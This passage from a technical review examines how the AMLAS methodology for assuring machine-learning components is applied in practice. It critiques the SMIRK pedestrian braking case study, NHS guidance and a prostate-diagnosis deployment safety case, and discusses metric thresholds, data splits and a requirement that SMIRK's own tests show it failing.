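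Festor and colleagues acknowledged these problems. They repeated their comparisons across a range of blood-pressure thresholds and concede that their choice of scenarios "may appear arbitrary". The available data also limited them. Two scenarios judge whether a patient has enough fluid by central venous pressure, which the team calls a poor proxy but the closest one in the records.

The team used the scenarios to set a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision during training, a figure it found by trial and error. The retrained model chose unsafe actions at 1.9% of data points, compared with 2.2% for clinicians. Because training and testing used the same four scenarios, this result shows that the team could teach the model to avoid them, but not that they were the right scenarios. Paterson and colleagues report that clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work closely together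 on this part. A team working only from the AMLAS documents would need clinicians just as much, because knowing AMLAS well could not replace them.

SMIRK posed an easier problem, and Borg and colleagues could rely on SOTIF (ISO 21448) for the hazard analysis. Under that standard, a team analyses each risk's consequences. If those are unacceptable, the team looks for the conditions that trigger the risk and changes the design if the system would respond badly to them.

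The hazard workshop identified two kinds of hazard. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is very severe, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian ("ghost braking"), which can be fatal too and which the driver cannot counteract. The system requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this requirement in two. The "if" became a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts an imminent collision, and the "only if" became a requirement to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data.

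This is the clearest published example of the link by a team without an AMLAS author, but it is incomplete. AMLAS expects artefact E to contain requirements on the component. Borg and colleagues instead describe the two hazards there and conclude that requirements on the model should address them.

A hazard standard may not be enough either. Manufacturer A was already following DCB0129, the NHS standard for managing clinical risk in health software, and was preparing the safety case it requires. So it had a process for analysing risks to patients, but had not explicitly linked those risks to its metrics.

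### The NHS supplementary guidance

Laher and colleagues recommended extra guidance for healthcare, which led to NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023. The guidance names no individual authors, but the University of York profile describes Laher as extending AMLAS for the NHS within the SAFR project, whose other partners were the British Standards Institution and Human Factors Everywhere. The guidance therefore came from much the same group of people as the review that recommended it.

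The guidance has five themes, and manufacturers are supposed to read it after AMLAS. For the hazard analysis, NHS Digital lists and briefly describes six existing techniques. These include SWIFT, in which a group works through prompts such as "what if...", and HAZOP, in which a group studies how a process might deviate from what its designers intended.

NHS Digital also identifies where clinicians should contribute, such as in describing the clinical pathway, developing the requirements on the model and checking the data. It addresses the review's main finding under the heading "High performance ≠ to safe performance", warning that a model can score well overall while failing on rare conditions, and that manufacturers should justify their choice of metric on clinical and safety grounds. Later themes cover bias, drift and how manufacturers and hospitals should share responsibility.

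NHS Digital's guidance should help a manufacturer that doesn't know how to begin a hazard analysis or whom to invite, but it is less useful to one that has a list of hazards and needs a threshold. It repeats AMLAS's instruction to derive the model's requirements from the system's and includes no worked example. The map of clinicians' contributions, which NHS Digital says is not prescriptive, has no entry for validating the requirements or for the learning stage, where somebody chooses between a model that misses more cancers and one that raises more false alarms.

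An outsider will also find a small inconsistency in where the evidence on drift belongs in the deployment argument. The summary table places it at S6.2, but the text below the table places it at S6.4.

No one seems to have published an evaluation of whether the guidance changed what manufacturers do. The University of York page on the project mentions well-received training and a case study that the team was still finalising. It also says that a main conclusion of the review was that AMLAS "aligns closely with actual practice". That is more positive than the review supports, since neither company explicitly passed safety requirements down to its model.

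### How an assessor can spot the skipped link

An assessor can pick one metric threshold in a finished safety case and work backwards to the hazard. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) did something like this in *The missing link*, using published templates for self-driving cars. One template includes sample claims that the car averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that an object detector finds traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, but nothing in the template connects the 87% to the crash rate. They found the same gap in an earlier argument pattern from the York group, which gave no details of how to refine system requirements into requirements on the model.

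Their own template fills the gap with a calculation that combines how often a risky situation arises (such as waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic), how often the model makes the specific sequence of errors that would be dangerous there, and how often a crash follows. The calculation assumes that the rest of the car works as designed.

The screening example has the same form. Of 10,000 women, 80 have cancer. The first reader misses 15% of those cancers, and model P misses two thirds of the ones the reader missed, which leaves 8 undetected. An assessor should be able to find a calculation like this, or an equivalent argument in words, in the safety case.

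In an AMLAS safety case, the team probably skipped the translation if artefact E already contains a sensitivity or an AUC, or if artefact H merely repeats E. The requirements argument also has a slot, J2.1, for justifying the translation. Hawkins and colleagues want this justification to cover the difficulties of translating and any requirement on the component that the model's requirements do not fully capture, such as a response time that depends on the hardware. Explaining that the metric is standard in the field does not address either point.

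The validation results (artefact J) should show that a model that only just met the requirements would still be safe enough in the system. Test results for the actual model don't belong there, because showing that the model met the requirements doesn't show that the requirements were right.

Another check is to imagine a change to the system and consider whether the threshold would change too. Manufacturer A has studied its software both as a second reader and as the only reader. A missed cancer is much more dangerous when nobody else looks at the image, so if a safety case used the same sensitivity threshold for both, the threshold probably didn't come from an analysis of the system.

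Some hazards will not show up in the metrics. Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate cancer system whose model classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the tissue, a hazard that AMLAS users discovered only after deployment. That case would count as a success in a sensitivity calculation. To foresee the hazard, an assessor would need to know, or ask, what pathologists do with the marked tissue.

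## Producing the data, training and verification evidence

Once a team has its thresholds, AMLAS stages 3 to 5 require it to produce data, train a model and test the model on images not used to develop it. Borg and colleagues' work on SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system, is the fullest public record of people other than the AMLAS authors doing this, though they had some help from a workshop. They published the counts behind their percentages, so a reader can redo the arithmetic.

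By the SMIRK team's own counts, the finished system fails one requirement as the team wrote it, and at close range it seems to miss a construction worker far more often than anyone else. The team nevertheless concludes that SMIRK meets all its requirements. Some of the problems in this evidence are the team's own mistakes, while others arise where AMLAS gives no instruction.

### Making the data in a simulator

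The team scripted all its images in the simulator. It placed each of eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue in 616 scenarios, varying the figure's speed, direction and distance. It also scripted 100 scenarios in which a plain geometric shape crosses the road, to represent objects that SMIRK should not brake for. It then divided the figures and shapes among the three data sets that AMLAS requires.

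| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Borg and colleagues kept the pedestrian figures used in testing out of the training data because the simulated images otherwise vary so little. This makes the tests harder, since the model can't pass by recognising a figure it was trained on. However, Hawkins and colleagues expect evidence that each of the three data sets meets the data requirements. SMIRK's requirements include images of every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain, but the development data contain no children or construction workers.

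The team checked the balance of the data over all three sets together. Children make up 12.5% of the pedestrians, men 50% and women 37.5%. The team chose these proportions to resemble fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden (12%, 57% and 31%), with extra women for fairness. Under AMLAS, the user decides whether the data should resemble deaths, all accidents or the population, and fatal accidents seem a sensible choice for a braking system. However, no single set has these proportions. The development data have no children, while a third of the verification images come from the boy's scenarios. Here the team departed from AMLAS rather than exposing a gap in it, although with one child and one construction worker in its catalogue, it could not have put both in every set without reusing the same pedestrian figures across sets.

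The simulator made other parts of the data stage almost trivial. It records exactly where each pedestrian is, so the team could take the labels as correct. The data also match the intended environment, because SMIRK will only run in the same simulator. Borg and colleagues expect data management to be one of the two stages that would change most for a real vehicle. Their work doesn't include an example of how to judge doubtful real-world labels.

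Even the simulated labels depend on an assumption about the simulator, which Hawkins and colleagues suggest might need an assurance process of its own. According to the project's code repository, RISE's *SMIRK*, the project provides no safety assurance of external tools and assumes that the development organisation could do so.

Hawkins and colleagues want verification data that test the model "to breaking point", with a focus on difficult conditions. SMIRK's verification images use the same 616 scenarios and clear daylight as the development images, but with new figures and shapes. The staff were more independent than the images, since the engineers from Infotiv who led the verification had no part in developing the model.

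Harder images were available even within SMIRK's fair-weather domain. The model missed 165 of the 1,031 pedestrians who were partly outside the camera's view, or 16%. It also missed 165 pedestrians within 50 metres, probably the same ones. Images of pedestrians partly out of view make up only 0.5% of the verification data, so they barely affect the overall result. A team trying to break the model would have generated many more of them.

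### What counts as a negative example

A negative example shows a model something it should not report. For a model that sorts photographs into "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", a negative example is a photograph without a pedestrian, and a team can count these. SMIRK uses YOLOv5, Ultralytics' open-source object detector, which draws a box around each pedestrian it finds. The detector should not report anything outside the correct box, so even an image with a pedestrian contains many negative examples.

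Real road footage includes signs, tree trunks, dogs and other objects without anyone having to add them, whereas everything in a simulated scene has to be scripted. Borg and colleagues report that hardly anything varied in their scenes apart from the clouds.

The team therefore added images without pedestrians, which make up just under 2% of the development data. Most of these show an empty road, and only 0.23% of the development images show a cylinder. The team found in experiments that the detector needed the cylinder images to learn to tell pedestrians from shapes.

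However, training on one shape did not teach the detector to tell other shapes from pedestrians. Borg and colleagues give no error rate for the shapes alone, but it can be calculated by subtracting the men's, women's and children's groups from the totals, which leaves exactly 1,000 images from the shape scenarios in each test set. The detector reported a pedestrian in 688 of these images in the sphere and cone group, and in 456 in the cube and pyramid group. SMIRK handles these false detections only because a second component, a filter for unfamiliar images, rejects them all.

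AMLAS offers little help with choosing negative examples for simulated data. Hawkins and colleagues discuss balance mainly as the number of samples in each class, but SMIRK has only one class. They also require the user to identify the gaps between a simulation and the real world and to show that those gaps don't matter. That requirement applies here, but it doesn't help a team choose which of the countless objects missing from the simulation to add. Borg and colleagues say that how to specify negative examples in simulated data is an open question.

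Their own requirement is still weaker than it needed to be. It is only that the data set "shall contain both positive and negative examples", so one image of each would satisfy it. They say they included it mainly to match an earlier paper and to "preempt related questions by safety assessors", and they left it out of the table that links data requirements to safety requirements. Elsewhere, they removed the word "sufficient" from borrowed requirements to make them more specific. They could have been specific here too, for example by requiring several kinds of object in the development data.

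### Choosing a model with a single score

Training a detector produces a series of candidate models, and the team needs a score to decide which one to keep. The usual scores are based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and correct boxes overlap, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A perfect match has an IoU of 1. A box that covers the top 40% of the correct box and nothing else has an IoU of 0.4.

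The detector also gives each box a confidence score. If the team accepts only confident detections, precision (the share of detections that are right) usually rises, but recall (the share of pedestrians found) falls. Average precision (AP) combines the two across all confidence levels. In AP@0.5, a detection counts as right when its IoU is at least 0.5.

By default, YOLOv5 selects a model using a weighted average of two scores. One is AP@0.5, weighted at 10%. The other, weighted at 90%, is the mean of the average precision at ten IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards tightly fitting boxes. Borg and colleagues used AP@0.5 alone because they thought a simpler score would be easier to interpret in a safety case. This seems reasonable for a braking system, which should brake for a person even if the box around them is loose. It also did no obvious harm to position accuracy. The largest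 error in the verification data was 12.8 cm, and the requirement allows 50 cm.

But a single score fits poorly with AMLAS, in which Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on one measure and describe model selection as a trade-off between requirements that may conflict. AP@0.5 doesn't weigh a missed pedestrian against braking for nothing, and it averages over confidence levels that SMIRK never uses. A near-maximum score may also have been too easy to reach. In the internal test, six of the eight groups of images that the team analysed scored exactly 0.995, although the number of missed pedestrians in those groups ranged from 0 to 172. If the candidate models' scores were equally close, the team could hardly have used them to choose between the models.

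The team did record its reasons for using this score, as AMLAS requires. Borg and colleagues also conclude from this choice that the whole project team needs to agree on the selection score, because it contains decisions about trade-offs.

The SMIRK team made its main trade-off later, when it chose how confident the detector must be before it reports a pedestrian. It picked a threshold of 0.448, at which the detector made false detections in 0.1% of the images set aside for choosing it. Borg and colleagues describe this as meeting the requirement "with a safety margin", but the requirement's limit is also 0.1%, so there appears to be no margin.

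Those images came from the development data, in which the only shape was the cylinder. With new shapes, the detector alone made false detections in 0.42% of the internal test images and 0.21% of the verification images within 80 metres. The team had tuned its threshold on cylinders, which the detector had already learned to ignore.

### When a detected pedestrian is a "false positive"

Borg and colleagues count a detection as a true positive if its IoU is at least 0.5 and as a false positive if it is lower. A false negative is a pedestrian for whom the detector draws no box. True negatives have no useful meaning here because nobody can count all the places where the detector correctly drew nothing.

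By these definitions, a detector can find a pedestrian and still produce a false positive. In one of the examples, the predicted box is much smaller than the correct one, and the IoU is 0.3. The correct box is that large only because it includes what is probably a single pixel of the pedestrian below the visible arm. In another, the predicted box is too large, and the IoU is 0.4. Braking would be correct if either pedestrian were in the car's path.

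The team spent a lot of time getting its members to understand that a detected pedestrian counts as a false positive if the detection fails the IoU test. Newcomers found this counterintuitive and wondered "how can a detected pedestrian ever be a FP?" Borg and colleagues advise organisations to explain these measures in internal training. They also recommend separate terms for the model and the car, with "false positive" for a detection that fails the IoU test and "ghost braking" for a car that brakes when it shouldn't. Training should also explain why SMIRK has a limit on false positives per image but none on the false positive rate, which would require a count of true negatives.

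With the filter in place, 23 false positives remained within 80 metres in the verification data. The filter had rejected every shape, so all 23 came from the pedestrian scenarios. Borg and colleagues attribute most of them to distant children with poorly fitting bounding boxes. The requirement limits false positives to prevent ghost braking, but this count mostly measures how well the boxes fit.

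The published counts also don't quite match the written definitions. Under the definitions, a pedestrian with a badly fitting box is a false positive, not a false negative. But in the internal test, the true positives and false negatives add up to exactly 135,139, the number of images with a pedestrian, so the team's software must have counted badly boxed pedestrians as false negatives too. This is cautious because it slightly overstates how many people SMIRK missed, but a reader who relied on the definitions would misunderstand the figures.

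AMLAS focuses on classification and does not define these terms for object detectors. Its closest equivalent to a cut-off is an example requirement that boxes be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits the pedestrian. A box that contained the whole pedestrian and was 10% larger in both dimensions would have an IoU of about 0.83, so a team that applied the example to detections would set a much stricter test than SMIRK's 0.5. Borg and colleagues used almost the same sentence as a requirement for their data labels, and chose 0.5 for detections after discussion within the team.

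### Percentages of what?

SMIRK's first performance requirement is to "identify pedestrians with an accuracy of 93%" when they are within 80 metres. In the results, this becomes a "TP rate" of at least 93%. On the internal test data, the detector alone had 101,320 true positives in 105,588 images, which Borg and colleagues report as 96.0%.

Those 105,588 images include some without a pedestrian, where a true positive is impossible. Adding the 173 false negatives to the true positives gives 101,493 images with a pedestrian, of which the detector got 99.8% right. The detector passes by either calculation, but even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.1% by the team's method. A perfect detector would have failed if more than 7% of the images had contained no pedestrian.

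The requirement's wording suggests that the team should have divided by the number of pedestrians, because it concerns identifying them "when they are within 80 m". The word "accuracy" makes this less clear, since it normally means the share of all answers that are right, including correct negatives. The figure comes from an AMLAS example that requires a component to detect anyone in a given area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". Hawkins and colleagues probably also meant to divide by the number of people, but they don't say so. The ambiguity therefore began in the methodology, and the team ran its tests without resolving it.

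It was less consistent in its separate analysis of children, where it divided by the number of pedestrians. The table shows both calculations for images within 80 metres. Borg and colleagues report the figures marked with an asterisk, and the others can be calculated from their counts.

| True positives as a share of | All images | Images with a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test, detector alone | 96.0%* | 99.8% |
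| Verification, detector alone | 96.1%* | 99.9% |
| Verification, with filter | 94.4%* | 98.0% |
| Verification, children only, with filter | 96.1% | 99.4%* |

The difference between SMIRK's results for children and for everyone is less than two percentage points when both are measured the same way. The reported figures, 99.4% for children and 94.4% for everyone, are five points apart, but they were measured differently.

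The choice of denominator matters much more outside the simulator, where most images of a country road contain nobody. Suppose a team collects 1,000 images and 100 of them contain a pedestrian within 50 metres. A perfect detector has 100 true positives, so its "TP rate" by SMIRK's method is 10% and it fails badly. SMIRK's second requirement allows a false negative rate of up to 7% within 50 metres, and SMIRK's method also divides by all images to calculate this rate. A detector that missed half of the 100 pedestrians would therefore have a false negative rate of 5% and pass this requirement.

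The limit on false positives per image has a similar weakness. Images from the shape scenarios make up less than 1% of the internal test data, so a detector can be wrong about most of them and still have a low overall rate. The detector alone failed this requirement, with a rate of 0.42% against a limit of 0.1%. If the team had generated about five times as many pedestrian images and no more shapes, the same detector would have passed with the same mistakes about cones and spheres. A limit on the share of shapes that the detector mistakes for people would avoid this problem.

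AMLAS requires measures that are "appropriate" for the safety requirements, so a reviewer could object to all three rates. But nothing in the guidance would prompt a user to check the denominator. The team's advice on internal training would be more useful if it covered checking the denominator as well as the IoU.

### What the filter costs

SMIRK's filter is an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds images badly when they are unlike its training data, so a large error suggests that the detector has found something unusual, and SMIRK rejects the detection. SMIRK applies the filter only to objects at least 10 metres away, because it proved unreliable at shorter distances. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it continues to ignore that object whatever later images show.

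The filter makes a large difference in both directions on the verification data.

| Measure | Detector alone | With filter | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives within 80 m | 330 (0.21% of images) | 23 (0.015%) | 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 m | 210 | 2,972 | None stated as a count |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 165 (0.18% of images) | 2,927 (3.2%) | 7% |
| Five-image sequences with at least two misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% | 3% in the test, 1% in the requirement |

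SMIRK needs the filter to stay within its limit on false positives. The filter makes it miss 14 times as many pedestrians, but the miss rate stays below the 7% limit and the reported "TP rate" of 94.4% is still above the 93% minimum.

The filter reduces false detections of a pedestrian in the shape images from 456 in 1,000 to none, but raises the share of pedestrians missed within 80 metres from 0.1% to 2.0%. These rates are a better guide to whether the filter is worthwhile than the ratio of added misses to removed false positives, which is about nine to one. That ratio depends on the mixture of images in the verification data, which contain about 200 images with a pedestrian for each image from a shape scenario, and a real road would have a different mixture.

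According to the team's hazard analysis, a driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses but can't counteract ghost braking. That is a reason to accept this trade-off, but Borg and colleagues don't give it when they report the results. They check each limit separately. AMLAS calls for an explicit explanation of trade-offs at this stage, so an assessor could reasonably ask for one.

The preprint also has a misprint in these figures. One table gives 2,972 misses within 50 metres with the filter, while two others give 2,927. The correct number is 2,927, because the filter removed 2,762 true positives within 50 metres and there were already 165 misses without it. In the faulty row, the number of misses and some of the scores match the results for 80 metres, so somebody probably copied them from there. The mistake doesn't affect whether SMIRK passes.

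### The requirement that SMIRK fails

The discrepancy in the last row of the table is more serious. SMIRK's fourth performance requirement is that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the system shall miss a pedestrian in no more than 20% of the images, so at most 1% of sequences may contain two or more misses. The team's test allowed 3%. The complete system had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it passed the test but failed the requirement.

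This requirement arguably addresses the real danger more directly than the others. The camera takes ten images a second, so a single miss loses a tenth of a second, but a run of misses could delay braking until it is too late. The filter makes runs of misses more likely because it never reconsiders an object it has rejected.

The intended figure may have been either the 3% or the 99%. Either way, the error is the team's, because AMLAS is clear enough that the verification activity for each safety requirement has to test the requirement the team wrote. The discrepancy remained even though the partners had formally inspected the requirements, engineers from a separate company led the verification, and the paper went through peer review. Each of those reviewers might have seen a number in the requirement, a number in the test and a passing result, without comparing the two numbers.

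### The pedestrian whom the filter rejects

The extra misses are also very unevenly distributed. Borg and colleagues report results separately for men, women and children, and the verification data contain one figure of each kind. The filter added 13 misses for the woman, 203 for the boy and 2,546 (92% of the increase) for the man, who is the construction worker.

All of the extra misses were within 50 metres. The three figures went through the same scenarios, so the construction worker should appear in about a third of the pedestrian-scenario images within that range, or roughly 30,700. On that assumption, SMIRK missed him in at least 8% of them. The 7% limit applies to all pedestrians together, so this doesn't formally break it. But another requirement is that SMIRK shall identify pedestrians within 50 metres "irrespective of their appearance", and this result doesn't seem to satisfy it.

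The most likely explanation is how the team divided its data. The team trained the filter on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and a construction worker may look too different from them. The filter would then be working as designed, by rejecting things that do not resemble its training data. On a real road, it would reject some people who work next to traffic.

The internal test did not reveal this problem. Its two figures wear the same styles of clothing as two figures in the development data, and the filter added only 20 misses within 80 metres. The problem appeared only in the verification data. This is a good argument for the separate third data set that AMLAS requires, since a team with only two sets might never have seen the problem.

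But Borg and colleagues do not discuss the construction worker. They call children "the most troublesome slice of data" and analyse them in detail. Children have the most misses overall, but nearly all are beyond 80 metres, outside the range the requirements cover. Within 50 metres, SMIRK's reported false negative rate for children is 0.81%. The label "male pedestrians" may have hidden the problem, because it doesn't show that the only man in the verification data is a construction worker.

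The 8% is an estimate. Anyone with the data could calculate the exact figure by running RISE's commands for evaluating the detector and the filter on only the construction worker's images.

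## Deploying the system and deciding that the argument is complete

A model that passes its tests on stored images still has to work with a real system's sensors, hardware and users. Stage 6 of AMLAS covers this. Someone must then decide whether the finished safety case is good enough for the system to go into use.

### What stage 6 asks for

In their 2025 version, Paterson and colleagues divide the stage into four activities. The team records what it assumes about the system around the model, checks that the actual hardware and software match those assumptions, tests the integrated component, and fills in the argument pattern. The pattern makes three main claims:

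- Differences between the expected platform and the actual one do not compromise the safety requirements.
- Integration testing shows that the deployment is sufficient.
- A process will manage any violations of the assumptions for as long as the system is in use.

A validation report supports the first claim, and a test plan and results support the second. For the third, the pattern supplies only the log of assumptions. The log can list what to monitor, but it isn't evidence that anyone is monitoring it, and none of the four activities involves building or running a monitor.

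Paterson and colleagues do explain what monitoring should involve. Online monitoring checks the component against its safety requirements while it runs, so that the system can switch to another component or mode if necessary. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that cast doubt on the requirements themselves. Online monitoring is hard for a component like their stop-sign detector, because a car on the road has no correct labels to check its detections against and so can't tell when it has missed a sign. They list developing monitoring mechanisms among their open questions.

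In the NHS Digital review, Manufacturer A deploys a frozen model and monitors it, and a multidisciplinary team must approve any change that affects the wider system's safety requirements. Manufacturer B wanted a record of every change and its effect on the output. Laher and colleagues concluded that stage 6 covers monitoring and modification in too little detail, and wanted to expand them into additional stages.

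They also noted that AMLAS places much of the responsibility for safe deployment on the manufacturer. It does not explicitly include the hospital, although it is flexible enough to do so. Manufacturer A fills this gap by asking each hospital to complete DCB0160, the NHS safety standard for organisations that deploy health software. The 2025 version of AMLAS still has six stages and gives the deploying organisation no explicit role in stage 6.

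### A deployment in three hospital trusts

The prostate cancer system that Paterson and colleagues mention shows why the hospital matters. Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, studied the Paige Prostate Suite, which three NHS trusts were trying out. The software looks for cancer in digital images of biopsies. If it finds any, it circles the most suspicious spot, maps the suspicious tissue and grades the cancer, but a pathologist makes the diagnosis.

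Paterson and colleagues call this an application of AMLAS. But Jia and colleagues, two of whom also wrote AMLAS, present a separate method and describe AMLAS as a way to evaluate a component during development. They mapped the route from biopsy to diagnosis, then applied five prompts to each flow of information: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. They identified a missed cancer under "omission" and a delayed result under "late". They also identified five hazards under "incorrect", in which the software correctly reports cancer but gets something else wrong, such as its location or grade.

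They identified eight hazards and found examples of four in three patients' images. In one image, the software correctly reported cancer but circled benign tissue. The cancer, 0.6 mm across, was elsewhere on the slide, and the tissue map covered it along with some benign areas. The map is an important safeguard, because in an earlier study without it, a pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign after the software circled the wrong place.

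It is less clear how many of the eight hazards were new. Jia and colleagues conclude that they found new hazards that nobody could have identified during development. But when they compare their list with the manufacturer's hazard log, they describe four of the eight as more precise versions of one existing entry, "false quantification and/or grading for cancer". One of these four is the under-marked tissue that Paterson and colleagues present as a new hazard.

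The best example of a problem specific to deployment came from one hospital's rule that the software could not see patients' identities. The hospital's systems removed the identities before sending the images and matched the results to patients afterwards, so a matching mistake could attach one patient's result to another patient. To prevent this, the hospital's IT specialists created a unique link for each patient's results. The three trusts connected the software in three different ways, so the manufacturer could hardly have analysed all of this in advance.

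The published safety case is unfinished. Its diagram marks all the lowest-level claims as still to be developed, because the evidence was to come from the wider evaluation and the hospital's clinical safety teams. Jia and colleagues also lacked the data to calculate how often each hazard occurs. According to the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), the wider evaluation has since provided new evidence that hospitals can use AI safely and effectively in routine diagnosis. Clare Verrill led that evaluation and co-wrote the safety case, so the two are not independent.

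### SMIRK's system tests

For stage 6, Borg and colleagues tested the complete braking system in the simulator. They varied the pedestrian's starting position, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the speed of the car. Their chosen values give 2,430 combinations, so they used pairwise testing, which aims to include every pair of values at least once (for example, a child with a fast car) but not every full combination. They ended up with 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a geometric shape.

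SMIRK started braking in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for a shape. In scenario 9, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.11 metres per second before hitting them. In scenario 5, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting them.

Both collisions count as passes because the test only requires SMIRK to start braking. This matches the system requirement, which only covers when to brake. It is also reasonable, since no braking system can avoid hitting everyone who appears 15 metres ahead. But a car that braked too weakly to help anyone would also pass.

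The short distance doesn't fully explain scenario 5. In scenario 9, the car slowed by about 8 metres per second within 15 metres, which takes an average deceleration of at least 3.7 metres per second squared. In scenario 5, the car and the pedestrian approached each other at no more than 19 metres per second, so they needed at least a second to meet. The same braking would have slowed the car by nearly 4 metres per second in that time, but the car slowed by only 0.01.

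The radar may have detected the pedestrian late. The team's measure of reaction time could not have shown this, because it starts only when the radar first predicts a collision within four seconds. By that measure, SMIRK reacted instantly in all 25 scenarios. Borg and colleagues report that it "brakes but barely reduces the speed", but don't explain why.

The scenarios also lack the complete pairwise coverage that Borg and colleagues claim. Six pedestrian figures and five directions make 30 pairs, which can't fit into 25 scenarios. Their published list contains 21 of the 30. Only one figure moves straight towards the car, in scenario 5, and the car hits it at almost full speed.

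In about half of the scenarios, the car's starting speed in the results is also outside the planned range. In scenario 6, for example, the plan has a fast car (15 to 20 metres per second), but the results give 3.73. In 13 of the 25 scenarios, the car starts at 6 metres per second (about 22 km/h) or less, which is slow for the country roads that SMIRK is designed for.

The results offer only weak reassurance about the construction worker, whom SMIRK's filter seems to reject in at least 8% of close-range images. Each figure appears in four or five scenarios, and SMIRK braked every time. But if SMIRK had an 8% chance of ignoring the construction worker in each scenario, it would still pass five in a row about two times in three. The team also repeated all the scenarios with random changes of up to 10%, but the paper reports only an overall pass.

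Borg and colleagues also acknowledge that more realistic radar signatures might have changed their results. They gave every pedestrian the same signature and every shape a simple spherical one.

SMIRK's log of predicted erroneous behaviour is meant to help the designers of other vehicle systems allow for its mistakes. The main entries that Borg and colleagues present are partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the filter's poor performance at close range. These entries do not include the collisions or the construction worker.

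### Who may decide

Two of SMIRK's final tests checked whether it recognises pedestrians and whether it ignores shapes. The paper's first three authors decided in an online meeting that it had passed both. All three worked for partners in the project, and none was among the Infotiv engineers who had verified the model separately from its developers.

Nothing in the 2025 text of AMLAS prevents a team from approving its own safety case. Paterson and colleagues say that a safety case can support decisions about deployment, but they don't say who should make those decisions. They do require verification to be independent of development, mainly so that test data don't leak into training. A team could meet that requirement by having somebody else verify its model, and still approve the safety case itself.

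Rules outside the methodology often decide whether a system is ready to deploy. The Paige software had to pass the hospital's internal validation, then get approval from the department and the trust. SMIRK will only ever run in a simulator, so no regulator or customer had to accept it.

The decision also depends on what "complete" means. Borg and colleagues claim that their safety case is complete, and they published it so that others could check. Zeller and Schnitzer at Siemens point out that the argument is huge even though SMIRK operates in very restricted conditions. They say it is still unclear whether the argument is "complete and detailed enough", but they don't identify anything missing.

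Both views could be right. SMIRK's safety case has all 34 artefacts that AMLAS prescribes, which anyone can check, but having them all does not show that the team thought of every way the system might fail.

### safe.trAIn's list of concerns

Zeller and Schnitzer tried to make this easier in safe.trAIn, the driverless train project. They considered AMLAS generic and instead organised the safety argument around 22 known problems, which they call AI safety concerns. These include inaccurate data labels, overfitting, lack of robustness and poor model design choices. The argument is that the system is safe with respect to AI if the team has dealt with each concern sufficiently.

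*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) explains the method using the part of the train's software that marks the track in camera images.

1. **Choose the relevant concerns.** A team that uses no synthetic data, for example, can drop the concern about synthetic data.
2. **Break each concern into goals for this system.** Labels can be inaccurate because one person marks only the metal rails while another marks the whole track. The goals are to have a sound labelling process, to check the labels and their effect on the model, and to detect bad labels automatically.
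3. **Write a requirement for each goal that is either true or false.** One is that a person has reviewed more than x% of the labels. Another is that a model trained on deliberately corrupted labels scores within a set distance, ε, of one trained on accurate labels.
4. **Measure and correct.** The team applies the measurements at the right points in the life cycle and fixes problems until it meets every requirement.

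This gives an outsider more specific prompts than AMLAS does, but the hardest decisions remain. Schnitzer and colleagues leave x and ε for a team of safety, AI and railway experts to set. For synthetic data, one of their requirements is

|score on real images − score on synthetic images| ≤ ε.

Suppose the track detector scores 0.86 on real images and 0.90 on synthetic ones. It passes if the experts chose an ε of 0.05 and fails if they chose 0.03. The method usefully requires them to choose before the test, but it doesn't give them a way to determine which value is safe. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that the effect of a concern on the whole system's safety may not be clear enough to determine a threshold.

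Some requirements are not numerical. Schnitzer and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks on the train's vision system because the project's risk analysis considered them very unlikely. The corresponding requirement is that the team can argue for the exclusion and that people with the relevant expertise approve it. This requirement is either true or false, as the method demands, but the answer may depend on which experts the team asks.

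Zeller and Schnitzer name suitable methods or documents for most of the concerns, but they report that the project could not show that it had dealt with four of them.

| Concern | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Problems with synthetic data | Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication that sufficiently showed the absence of this problem, and the project could not show it either |
| Unreliability in corner cases | Methods to identify the rare situations, and a reliable detector of unfamiliar ones during operation |
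| Uncertainty | The project did not address this |
| Data drift | Methods exist, but the project had not applied them to the train |

The first two concerns are largely research problems, while the other two are mostly work that the project had not done. Schnitzer and colleagues had already written two requirements for synthetic data in 2024, so a well-formed requirement does not guarantee that a team can produce the evidence. Three of the four concerns also involve monitoring the system in operation, which AMLAS develops less than any other part of stage 6.

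The project dismissed a fifth concern, concept drift, as irrelevant. Zeller and Schnitzer assume that obstacles will not change much over time; for example, humans will not evolve during a train's lifetime. That is true of humans, but trains can stay in service for decades, and new kinds of vehicle may well appear at level crossings in that time, so an assessor might reasonably want a better argument.

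The list would probably have helped the SMIRK team. "Insufficient data representation" and "inappropriate data splitting" both describe the absence of construction workers from SMIRK's training data. Working through those entries would have given the team a reason to check which figures were in each data set. But no entry would have prompted them to notice that one of their tests allowed three times as many failures as the requirement did.

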